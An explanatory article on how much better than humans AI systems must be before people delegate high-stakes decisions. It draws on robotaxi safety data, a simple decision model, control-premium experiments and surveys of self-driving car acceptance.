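# How Much Better Than Humans AI Must Be Before People Delegate High-Stakes Decisions

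## Delegating a decision and measuring how much better AI is

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system's decision take effect without a person deciding the case. Delegation matters most in driving, medicine, law and finance, where a wrong decision can cost someone their health, liberty or savings. In these fields, people often leave decisions to humans even when an AI system makes fewer errors, and sometimes delegate to a system whose record does not justify it.

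A passenger who orders an ordinary Uber in Austin or Atlanta may be offered a driverless car from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*, the fare is the same, and the app asks for confirmation before it sends the car. In March 2026 Uber began a similar service in Las Vegas with cars from Motional, a Hyundai company, and passengers there can also switch to a car with a driver (Uber, 2026). The Motional cars had an operator behind the wheel at first, but by early December they were running without one, as Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*.

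Since the price is the same, the passenger weighs convenience, curiosity, privacy and the chance of getting hurt. The *required advantage* is the smallest reduction in errors or harm, compared with a stated human alternative, at which a person or institution will delegate. Here, it is how much lower the chance of getting hurt must be in the driverless car before the passenger confirms the ride. It could be zero, or negative for someone who enjoys the novelty enough to accept more risk. Some passengers will refuse however safe the car is.

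### Advice, review and delegation

An AI system can advise a person who then decides, prepare or start an action that a person may stop, or act without anyone deciding the case. Only the last is delegation, and calling all three "using AI" causes much confusion.

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes with which doctors report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical software by the role its output plays. "Assistive" software supplies relevant data without interpreting them. "Augmentative" software derives something new, such as a risk score, for use in a patient's care. "Autonomous" software draws its own conclusions and is divided into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor must accept or reject. Level II software acts on its own conclusions but must leave a reasonable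 opportunity to stop it, for instance by sending an alert. Level III software starts the treatment step automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

So "autonomous" covers more than delegation. A Level I product gives advice, however definite, while a Level III product makes a delegated decision. Whether a Level II decision is delegated depends on what happens after the alert. A person has decided if a doctor reads the alert and lets the action go ahead, but not if the alert goes unread.

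The same doubt applies to most arrangements with a human "in the loop". *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how supervision can become a rubber stamp when the work is hurried or the volume is high, because the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. *Automation bias*, which means following an automated system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, makes the problem worse. Requiring a person to sign every decision therefore does not guarantee that a person makes it.

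Better performance does not by itself give an AI system more autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for a user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and treats the choice among them as a design decision, separate from what the system can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to ask before each step, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

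People may also decline to delegate to an AI system they trust. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could reject the AI's help, verify its work or delegate fully. Across 392 trials, they verified in 59%, rejected in 29% and delegated in 12%. Even when they rated their trust as high, they kept control in 79% of those trials. This is one small experiment, but it is a reason to be cautious about surveys that treat trust in AI as willingness to delegate.

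### Better than whom

A claim that AI is better needs a *human comparator*, which may be the average person, the best expert, oneself, or the professional one would otherwise use. For the Uber passenger, the comparator is the driver who would have come instead.

Nobody has published the figures for that comparison. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. In other research it has used a tougher standard, a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watching the hazard. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because no one knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Public records of crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers are not detailed enough to calculate their crash rate either.

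An AI's measured advantage can depend more on which humans it is compared with than on its own performance. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. Human drivers on comparable streets had 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so their rate was ten times Waymo's in San Francisco and about three and a half times Waymo's in Phoenix.

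People who would otherwise drive themselves can also compare a driverless car with their own driving. Bonnefon, in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, asks what a rational buyer should make of a car that is 10% safer than the average driver. An average driver gains by buying it, and a poor driver gains more. A driver who is much better than average would be taking on more risk, so declining the car makes sense if they have judged their own driving correctly.

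In medicine, the alternative to the AI may be a leading specialist or no doctor at all. A system that is a poor substitute for the specialist can still be a large improvement on having no doctor. *The social consequences of AI delegation* makes this point about people who cannot reach or afford a professional.

### Percentages, multiples and percentiles

Companies tend to report percentage reductions, while people are often asked what they want as a multiple ("twice as safe"). If an AI system has a fraction *r* fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, it has 1 − *r* times as many crashes and is 1/(1 − *r*) times as safe. A system that is *m* times as safe has a fraction 1 − 1/*m* fewer crashes per mile.

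| Reduction in crashes | Crashes left for every 100 by human drivers | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 75% | 25 | 4 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |

Waymo has 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, which it also gives as twenty times fewer. It has 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or about 5.6 times fewer. MacTech (2018) reported an early survey in which the public wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer crashes.

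The two scales give different impressions near the top. Moving from 80% to 95% takes a car from five times as safe to twenty times, but prevents 15 more crashes out of every 100. Moving from nothing to 50% only doubles safety, but prevents 50. Multiples suit a passenger comparing the danger of one ride with another, while percentages suit someone counting injuries avoided.

Miles between crashes mislead in a similar way. Waymo quotes an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of good practices for research on automated vehicles. One system drives 1 million miles per crash where humans drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where humans drive 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than humans, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

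Comparisons of crash rates depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That makes one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it looks twice as dangerous next to a human rate of one crash per 200 miles.

Survey questions can contain the same sort of slip. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) told respondents in one survey that an average driver has a 1 in 600 lifetime chance of dying in a crash, that a car 10% safer would make it 1 in 660, and that a car 50% safer would make it 1 in 1,200. The 660 comes from multiplying 600 by 1.1, a method that would give 1 in 900 for the car that is 50% safer. The 1,200 comes from halving the risk, and reducing the risk by 10% in the same way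 would give 1 in 667. The difference between the two methods is trivial at 10% and large at 50%, and respondents could hardly have been expected to notice the inconsistency.

A percentile, such as "safer than 75% of drivers", is a different scale. It gives a rank, which can be converted into a crash rate only if one knows how widely drivers differ. If nine out of ten drivers each have one crash over some long distance and the tenth has eleven, the average is two. A self-driving car that has two crashes over the same distance matches that average but is more dangerous than nine of the ten drivers. A car with 50% fewer crashes than average only ties with those nine. If all drivers were nearly alike, a car could be safer than three quarters of them with just one or two percent fewer crashes than average.

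People can easily confuse "safer than 75% of drivers" with "75% fewer crashes". Shariff and colleagues' first survey expressed safety as the percentage of accidents eliminated. They later suspected that many respondents had read this as a percentile, so they used percentiles in the second survey.

### Rare, severe errors

People also can't learn much from an average about the errors they fear most. Suppose a doctor misreads ten scans in a hundred, and each mistake means a second visit for the patient. Software misreads five, and one of those is a missed cancer. Most patients would be right to prefer the doctor, even though the software makes half as many errors.

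Severe errors are also the hardest to measure because they are rare. Over 271 million driverless miles, Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. It had 55 fewer serious injury crashes, a 95% reduction. Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths alone because it has not driven enough miles to make one statistically meaningful.

A rough calculation shows why. Bonnefon uses seven deaths per billion miles as an illustrative figure for human drivers, which works out to about two deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a one in seven chance of causing no deaths over that distance. This doesn't weaken the injury figures, and fewer serious injuries are good evidence that deaths will fall too. But that is still an inference, and a person whose required advantage concerns death may reasonably want it confirmed.

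An average also applies only to the mix of cases behind it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts point out that Waymo's cars have driven only on urban roads mapped in advance. A lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Bonnefon's example is a car that leaves cyclists slightly less room when it overtakes. Each pass is nearly harmless, but with tens of thousands of cars, there would be a few fewer victims among passengers and a few more among cyclists each year.

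### Whose advantage

How much better AI must be before people delegate a decision depends on whose requirement it is. The cyclist, for example, never gets to confirm the decision. Three parties have a say in most high-stakes decisions, and there is no reason why they should all require the same advantage.

The person affected (the passenger, patient, borrower or defendant) bears the consequences of an error and usually cares about the risk in their own case. Passengers may compare the AI's driving with their own.

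Professionals who may lose a decision to AI have other things at stake, including income, standing and responsibility for the outcome. Doctors and judges can often *override* the system, meaning depart from its recommendation, but taxi drivers cannot, and even a very low crash rate does not make up for losing their living. Stenlund (2026), in *Ubers helomvändning*, reports that Uber has joined American unions in trying to slow the spread of robotaxis, arguing that drivers need protection, and wants platforms to be required to combine driverless cars with human drivers. Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, writes that Uber failed to build a winning robotaxi and is now lobbying in Washington and New Jersey for a rule that would suit its business.

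An institution that permits, pays for or insures the system looks at totals. Bonnefon imagines self-driving cars that cut deaths from seven to five per billion miles, but are so pleasant that people travel twice as far. Every passenger is safer per mile, yet yearly deaths rise from seven to ten. A regulator could object to that outcome even though each passenger was right to get in. An insurer looks at claims because it pays them. Uber also acts as an institution when it bars teenagers' accounts from driverless rides, even if the teenagers and their parents would accept the rides.

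Institutions may also use the same document for different decisions. In *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the AMA expects doctors to use the medical categories to see how much oversight a product needs, payers to use them to set coverage, and regulators to use them to make quality policy. Waymo distinguishes the claim that its system is "safer than local drivers" from the claim that it is "safe enough". It makes the second claim in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which it completes before releasing a new version.

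### Terms for how people choose

*Algorithm aversion* is preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm performs at least as well. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving the same advice more weight when one believes it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They are not exact opposites, because only algorithm aversion requires the algorithm to perform at least as well as the human.

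The *better-than-average effect* is a form of overconfidence in which most people rate their own skill above the average. Nine out of ten people can be better than the mean, as in the example of the ten drivers, so a clearer test is whether more than half place themselves in the top half. The related *control premium* is how much people will give up in expected results to keep a decision in their own hands. A person can demand a large advantage from AI because of aversion, overconfidence or a desire for control, or for none of these reasons, like Bonnefon's excellent driver.

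*Stated preference* is what people say they would choose, and *revealed preference* is what they choose when the choice is real. Shariff and colleagues warn that answers about hypothetical cars may differ from what buyers eventually do. Real choices are also limited as evidence. The Uber passenger's decision to accept the ride shows that the passenger believed the car was safe enough, but that belief may be far from the measured crash rate. It does not show how much less safe the car could have been before the passenger refused. The passenger may also be atypical, because Uber lets people who are keen on driverless cars raise their chances of getting one.

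## Theory: when handing over a decision pays

A small model shows what determines how much better the AI must be. It compares the harm a person expects from keeping a decision with the harm they expect from delegating it, and has a separate term for each common reason people are reluctant to delegate.

### A formula for the required advantage

If the average human causes harm of 1, a person who thinks their own error rate is (1 − *s*) times the average expects to cause harm of 1 − *s*. An AI system that makes a fraction *a* fewer errors than the average human causes harm of 1 − *a*. Someone who cares only about expected harm should delegate as soon as *a* is larger than *s*. A driver who believes they crash about a third as often as the average driver has an *s* of 0.66, so for this driver a self-driving car must have more than 66% fewer crashes than average. Drivers do tend to rate themselves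 well above average, but 0.66 and the other values below are only illustrations.

The driver may also want to stay in control. Let *k* be the extra harm they would accept to keep control. If *k* is 0.1, a tenth of the average driver's risk, the required reduction rises from 66% to 76%.

People may also give more weight to harm done by a machine than to the same harm done by a person. If they weight machine harm by a factor λ = 1.25, four machine crashes are as bad to them as five human ones, and the requirement becomes about 81%.

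Finally, the driver may not believe the announced figure. If they credit only a fraction *w* of it, and *w* is 0.9, an announced 50% counts as 45%. With all four terms in place they delegate when

λ(1 − *wa*) + *k* < 1 − *s*

and solving for *a* gives the required advantage:

*a* > [1 − (1 − *s* − *k*)/λ] / *w*

For this driver it is about 90%. Judging on risk alone, the driver would have accepted a car three times as safe as the average driver. With the three added terms, the driver wants one ten times as safe, even though none of those terms looks extreme.

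If *w* falls to 0.8, no advantage is enough. This driver expects even a car that never crashes to have 20 crashes for every 100 by average drivers. The driver counts each of those as 1.25 crashes, which makes 25, and adds 10 for the loss of control. The total of 35 is just more than the 34 the driver expects from their own driving.

Doubt lowers perceived safety most for the safest systems. Someone who believes nine tenths of a claimed 95% reduction expects 14.5 crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have, instead of 5, so a car that is twenty times as safe seems about seven times as safe. The driver in the example needs to believe in a reduction of at least 81%. They would discount Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes to 74%, which is too low, and its 95% reduction in serious injury crashes to 86%, which is enough.

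The terms can also favor delegation. Convenience acts as a negative *k*, because a tired commuter may accept some extra risk to stop driving. A driver who knows they are drunk has a negative *s*. If they think they are twice as dangerous as the average driver, and the other terms are unchanged, they should accept a car 1.5 times as dangerous as the average driver. Hype can push *w* above 1. Any of these could lead someone to delegate to a system that doesn't merit it.

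### Who gives up the decision

A passenger in a stranger's car has no skill of their own at stake and no control to lose, so both *s* and *k* are zero. With the same λ and *w* as the driver, they need a reduction of only about 22%.

| Who gives up the decision | *s* | *k* | λ | *w* | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who thinks they crash a third as often as average | 0.66 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 90% |
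| The same driver, with more doubt about the figures | 0.66 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | None is enough |
| Driver who thinks they are average | 0 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 31% |
| Passenger whose usual driver seems twice as safe as average | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 67% |
| Passenger in a stranger's car | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 22% |

The model therefore predicts that who gives up the decision matters more than the domain. Patients, defendants and most borrowers already have someone else deciding for them, like passengers, while doctors, judges and people who pick their own investments make the decisions themselves, like drivers. The model predicts that doctors will resist giving up a diagnosis more than patients resist receiving one from a machine, and that this difference will be larger than the difference between patients and passengers.

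This depends on λ and *w* varying only modestly between fields. If people in one field counted machine harm at 1.5 instead of 1.25, the passenger's requirement would rise from 22% to 37%, still far below the confident driver's 90%. The pattern would not hold in a field where people barely believed the figures, or where they were strongly loyal to a particular professional, since *s* describes whichever human would otherwise decide. A patient who thinks their surgeon is the best in the region is in much the same position as someone who thinks that of themselves.

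### Good reasons and bad ones

A high requirement isn't necessarily a mistake. An excellent driver's *s* is real, and they may have private evidence of it in a long clean record. But if drivers in general, weighted by how far they drive, think they crash less than average, some of them are wrong. The mistaken part of *s* is overconfidence, and it is hard for any one driver to know whether their own *s* includes it.

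People also have good reason to doubt a vendor's figures, because the company chooses the comparison and its average covers only the cases it tested. A person with an unusual case may be right to use a lower *w* than everyone else. They may also lower it too far, for instance after seeing an algorithm make one mistake.

Another reason for doubt is that a system with a high average score can be much less consistent than that score suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph, arranged in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the same five succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups. Small differences between models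 also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test.

The average error rate is still the right figure for a long run of separate decisions, because expected harm depends only on that rate, however the errors are distributed. Consistency matters in its own right when one error ruins the whole outcome, as in a treatment with sixteen steps. If the top models had made errors at the same rate but independently, they would have been perfect on only about 60% of the groups. They were perfect on 86%, so their errors cluster on particular questions, which helps anyone who can learn which questions those are.

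People and models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of questions. The volunteers in Kelly and colleagues' study were weakest on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did worst on images, which people found easiest. The best models were more accurate overall than people, who averaged 91% on the original question from each group, but they still made errors that would look absurd to a person. The comparison is rough, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had failed and that at least three of four people had solved. The questions were also puzzles, not high-stakes decisions.

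The models' errors also overlap. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A patient who asks a second AI for a second opinion may therefore learn less than they expect. If thousands of doctors each misjudge a rare condition, their mistakes differ and some doctors catch others' errors, whereas one program used everywhere repeats the same mistake until somebody notices. A hospital system or an insurer can therefore reasonably set λ above 1. The argument is much weaker for a single passenger, whose chance of being hurt on one trip is the same whether or not other cars fail at the same moment.

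The rest of λ is harder to defend. In *Risk within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argued that society often gives too much weight to the risks of acting, compared with the risks of failing to act, and to risks from frontier technologies whose size is hard to estimate. An injury caused by a new AI system falls into both categories. The injuries the system would have prevented result from failing to adopt it and involve a familiar technology, so they get less weight.

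### What people pay to keep control

Of the four terms, economists have measured *k* most directly. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let people bet on whether they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own estimates of the odds, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time, giving up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

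*The Control Premium*, a working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), gives the full design. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated their own and their partner's chances of getting it right. Then, with those estimates on the screen, they chose between a bet that paid $20 if they were right and one that paid $20 if their partner was. Someone who thought the partner had the better chance and still bet on themselves was knowingly giving up expected winnings to keep control.

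Participants gave their estimates first, so the researchers could separate the desire for control from overconfidence. In the working paper, people bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, but would have done so 50% of the time with accurate beliefs. Overconfidence explained about two thirds of the difference, and the desire for control explained the rest. In the published version, the gap between what people did and what their own estimates justified is more than twice as wide, so the split is not firmly settled.

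The control premium also varied a great deal between individuals. The most common result was no premium, but more than a quarter of participants had a positive one and some preferred to give control away, so an average *k* describes few people.

Owens and colleagues also gave some participants more information about the partner, including an earlier quiz score, but the premium hardly fell. If the same is true of AI, publishing better safety data will raise *w* but not change *k*. Leaving out the estimates had a clearer effect, as people who saw only the questions bet on themselves more often. Seeing the odds seems to restrain people, although the choices of the group without estimates reflect overconfidence as well as the wish for control.

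Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a figure of similar size using a different method. One participant, the principal, could keep a decision or pass it to another, the agent. Whoever decided picked one of two projects and chose how much costly effort to put into it, which set the chance of success. The principal had to state the minimum effort from the agent at which they would hand over the decision, which is a small-scale version of a required advantage.

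At that threshold, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs, so Bartling and colleagues later showed principals the two gambles without mentioning who had made the decision, and asked what each was worth. In the 2013 working paper, principals valued the gambles from delegating 16.7% more on average than those from keeping the decision, which means they had required a better gamble before they would delegate. This premium appeared under ten different sets of payoffs and grew with the stakes.

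These percentages apply only loosely to driving, because the experiments involved small winnings instead of injuries. If the confident driver would accept extra risk equal to 8% to 17% of the risk they see in their own driving to keep control, *k* is between about 0.03 and 0.06, and their requirement falls from 90% to somewhere between 83% and 86%. Setting *k* to zero would lower it only to 81%, while setting *s* to zero would lower it to 31%. On these numbers, confidence in their own skill keeps drivers from delegating far more than the wish for control does.

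The participants in both experiments gave up control to another person. Because the premium would apply equally to a chauffeur and a driverless car, it cannot explain why a passenger prefers one to the other. Participants also paid for control out of their own earnings, which a doctor or judge often does not. A doctor who keeps a decision that an AI system would have made better has the satisfaction of control, while the patient suffers the consequences of the errors. The 8% to 17% range is therefore a poor guide to how much professionals will sacrifice to keep control.

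Whether a control premium is a bias depends partly on values. Owens and colleagues point out that people are clearly worse off when they lose out because of a mistaken belief, but may not be when they accept a loss for the sake of control. This argument defends people who bear the risk themselves, but not a driver who endangers a cyclist.

### Voluntary and imposed risks

An older argument suggests that people should demand more safety as passengers than as drivers. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths from various activities with their benefits and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Driving oneself is a voluntary risk, while riding in or walking near a machine that someone else controls looks more like an involuntary one.

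Starr took accident statistics as evidence of what society had found acceptable. He found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, for voluntary and involuntary activities alike. When Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted his data in *Revealed Preferences*, a power of 1.8 fitted the voluntary data better. The involuntary curve rested on four points, one of them natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Without that point, the best fit was about a sixth power. The two curves then crossed, so acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks did not differ by a fixed factor of 1,000.

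The inputs were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that utility industry sales would put the value at no more than about $100. They also objected to the method itself, because accident records show how dangerous an activity was but not how dangerous people thought it was, and because past acceptance may not carry over to a changed society. They rejected only the number, and still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to acceptance.

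Even if Starr's ratio were correct, it would not measure the advantage people require of AI. Starr compared the risks people tolerate in different activities, whereas a required advantage compares an AI system with a human doing the same thing. A pedestrian does not choose the risk from a human driver or from an AI one. If people counted machine harm 1,000 times as heavily as human harm, even a passenger who believed the safety figures would want 99.9% fewer crashes than with a human driver, and hardly anyone would ride in a Waymo.

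### Choosing which cases to hand over

The formula treats delegation as all or nothing and the human's skill as fixed, but an institution often has to divide the work, and its choice can change how well people perform. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who gives the final say either to an employee or to an AI system. The AI finds the employer's best option with some probability. The employee can find an option only by making an effort, and prefers one worth somewhat less to the employer.

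If the employee's effort never changed, the employer would always do at least as well by giving the AI the final say. Who decides matters only when both have found an option, and in that case the AI's option is better for the employer. But an employee whom the AI will often overrule has less reason to look for options, and may "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the AI the final say therefore helps the employer only if the gain from the AI's better options outweighs the loss from the employee's reduced effort.

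In the simplest worked case, the employee's preferred option is worth 90% of the best one to the employer, and an employee working alone always finds it. If an AI with the final say finds the best option 44% of the time, the employer gets only 72% of the best possible payoff, instead of the 90% it would get without the AI. The employer does better with no AI until the AI succeeds about 89% of the time. This case overstates how well people do alone, since few never fail. When the employee's effort responds less to the AI, or the employee's aims are further from the employer's, a better AI always helps. Still, the example shows why an institution may require a larger advantage than the error rates alone would justify, and why a fairly good AI can do worse than none.

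Athey and colleagues also note that people still have an advantage when the relevant information is hard to digitise or the case is unusual, as when a driver meets an odd layout of roadworks. A person who can recognise such cases can decide them and delegate the rest.

In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) analyse delegation when a person sees some features of each case and a machine sees others. The person hands over the kinds of cases where they expect the machine to do better, and the machine then acts on them without review.

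In one of their examples, the right action in each case is a number, such as the most one should pay for an item, and the penalty is the square of the distance from it. People can distinguish four equally common kinds of case. They handle one perfectly and the other three badly, with an average penalty of 204 across all four. A machine designed to do as well as possible on every case scores 202, almost the same. But if the person keeps the kind they are good at and delegates the other three, the average penalty falls to about 55.

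Redesigning the machine for only those three kinds lowers the penalty to about 5. If the redesigned machine were used on every case, its penalty would be about 268, clearly worse than the person's. So it can make sense to hand three quarters of the cases to a system that does no better than the person overall, or does worse. An institution that requires a single advantage across a whole job, such as reading scans or setting bail, can reject a system that would be useful for part of it.

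This relies on people knowing, for each kind of case, whether they or the machine will do better. Greenwood and colleagues assume people learn this from experience, which is harder with current AI models because their errors are clustered and unfamiliar. Overconfident people will also keep cases they should delegate, and people who value control will delegate only if the machine is better by some margin. The researchers note that their model could include such a margin, but that their results might not hold if it did.

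A firm that wants people to use its machine as widely as possible may design it to be just good enough in every kind of case, rather than excellent in a few. Greenwood and colleagues show that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best design, even though each person is right to delegate given the machine on offer. Similarly, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) finds, in a model of human judgment and machine prediction, that people will delegate some decisions that would have been better with human input.

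## Surveys: how good people say AI must be

Most of the figures quoted for how much better than humans AI must be come from surveys about self-driving cars, because researchers in that field have tried to find out how safe is safe enough. In medicine, finance and law, pollsters usually ask whether people are comfortable with AI and whether a human should check its work, so their polls provide little evidence of how well the AI would have to perform.

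### Cars four to five times as safe

The best-known figure, that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers, comes from a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked a random half of them about human-driven cars and the other half about self-driving cars. Respondents rated each of several risk levels, stated as one death per given number of kilometers driven or of inhabitants, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

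The researchers inferred the figure of four times as safe from the survey answers; no respondent stated it. They fitted a curve to each group's answers, one group for self-driving cars and one for human-driven cars, and compared the risks that the same share of people would accept from each. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu said that participants "implicitly" held this view. Respondents did not have to work with percentages, and because each person saw only one kind of car, nobody could rate the self-driving car lower by comparing it with a human-driven one.

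But the method can also turn a small difference in attitude into a large multiple. Liu and colleagues related acceptance to the logarithm of risk, so each tenfold drop in deaths raises the share who accept by about the same number of percentage points. If that number were ten, a gap of six or seven points between the two groups would come out as "four to five times as safe". With about 250 people in each group and a convenience sample, chance could produce a gap of four or five points.

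The absolute levels are even harder to take at face value. Traffic kills about 17.4 people in every 100,000 worldwide each year. According to a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), this is 350 times the risk that half the respondents would accept from self-driving cars. The risk they would accept works out to one death a year per two million people. If the factor of four to five also holds at that point, half of the other group would accept human-driven cars only if the risk were 70 to 90 times lower than today's, yet people in Tianjin drive, ride and cross the road in today's traffic.

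The researchers still proposed a scale for regulators based on these answers. Self-driving cars less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable, cars four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and cars a hundred times as safe, roughly as safe as trains and airliners, would be broadly acceptable. The ratio between the two groups' answers is more useful, because any tendency to demand impossible levels of safety on a questionnaire should affect both groups alike.

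Some of the same researchers have found this ratio again in further studies. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, found it in China and South Korea. Participants accepted less risk from a self-driving car than from a human-driven car described as having the same safety record, and lower trust explained this better than stronger negative feelings did. In the previous section's model, this suggests doubt about the figures (a low *w*) more than a special dislike of harm by machines (a high λ), though answers to a question about trust can reflect both.

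### Asking people for a number

Shariff and colleagues asked the question more directly, in three studies with 4,566 Americans in all. The first surveyed 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel run by the polling company YouGov. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft had begun to offer self-driving cars, and the other half that the companies had begun measuring how safely each human driver drove. Everyone used a slider from 0% to 100% to show what percentage of the average driver's accidents the car or driver would have to avoid before they would accept a ride.

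Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had estimated that allowing such cars early, instead of waiting for near-perfect ones, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The survey result matters for policy because saving those lives depends on people riding in the cars.

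The 11% is weak evidence of reluctance about machines, however, because slightly fewer people accepted a human driver with the same record at this lowest level of safety. When the car or driver avoided 75% or 90% of accidents, significantly more people would ride with the human.

The same respondents estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and only 7% gave a figure below 10%. Nearly everyone therefore believed they would be safer driving themselves than riding in the car that was 10% safer. That belief would lead them to refuse the car whether a person or a machine was driving it.

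The question does not quite measure a driver's own risk, though, because if everyone drove like the respondent, the other cars would be safer too. Suppose every crash involves two cars and its likelihood is proportional to the carelessness of each driver. A driver half as careless as average would have half as many crashes in today's traffic, but if everyone drove that way, there would be only a quarter as many crashes. On that assumption, eliminating 66% of crashes would require drivers who each crash 42% less than average in today's traffic. Using 42% in the model instead of 66% lowers the confident driver's requirement from 90% to 68%. Both figures are approximate, because many crashes involve only one car and few respondents will have thought the question through.

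### Trouble with the scale

The slider in the first study did not let people say they drive worse than average. Partly for that reason, the second study used percentiles. It asked 896 other Americans to place themselves, and the car or driver they would accept, in a ranking of all drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, which is clearer evidence of overconfidence than the median of 66% on the first scale.

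The new question was also confusing. It asked how much safer than the average human a self-driving car would have to be before the respondent would buy one. The examples then gave lifetime chances of dying, and respondents used a slider to say what share of drivers the car must beat before they would ride in it. The top of the slider read "Only if it were 100% safe", which is not a share of drivers. A respondent who wanted a nearly perfect car and one who wanted a car as good as the best human drivers could have chosen almost the same point on the slider.

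People again demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety. Nineteen respondents would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers in the country, but only one would ride with a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues guess that these respondents are enthusiasts, who would accept a self-driving car even if it were less safe than a human driver.

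The third study, with 1,925 online workers in May 2018, used the ranking again. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

The figure for the human driver is useful because it can be compared with what people do. Uber riders take whoever the app sends, without asking for a driver in the top third. Some may assume that people who drive for a living are better than most, but part of the 68 is probably the same exaggeration that appeared in Tianjin, and the 79 presumably contains it too. The difference between the two figures, 11 points, is how much more people require of the machine than of the human.

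That difference is modest. If respondents read the scale as a percentage of accidents avoided, a car at 79% has 21 accidents for every 32 that a driver at 68% has, so the car must be about 1.5 times as safe. If they read it as a ranking, and the driver at the 84th percentile of risk crashes 2.7 times as often as the typical one (a moderate spread), the car must be about 1.4 times as safe. Either way, the car must have around a third fewer crashes, somewhat more than the 22% reduction that the model gave for a passenger in a stranger's car.

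This is a long way from the four to five times that Liu's team found. The American rankings would yield a factor of four only if one driver in six crashed more than fifty times as often as the typical driver. The studies differ in their methods as well as their countries and samples, and either team's figure might change if that team used the other's questions, so "four to five times as safe" is a shaky basis for a regulation.

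### What one's own driving has to do with it

In both national surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer car. Whether respondents thought they drove better than a car at a given safety level was a stronger predictor of their willingness to ride in it than their age or sex. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found a similar pattern in an online sample of American drivers. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than their own driving before they would ride in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads.

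The correlation does not prove that overconfidence causes the high demands or that correcting it would lower them. People gave both answers on the same kind of slider, so someone who tends to pull sliders to the right will score high on both. Cautious people may also drive carefully and want careful cars, without one causing the other.

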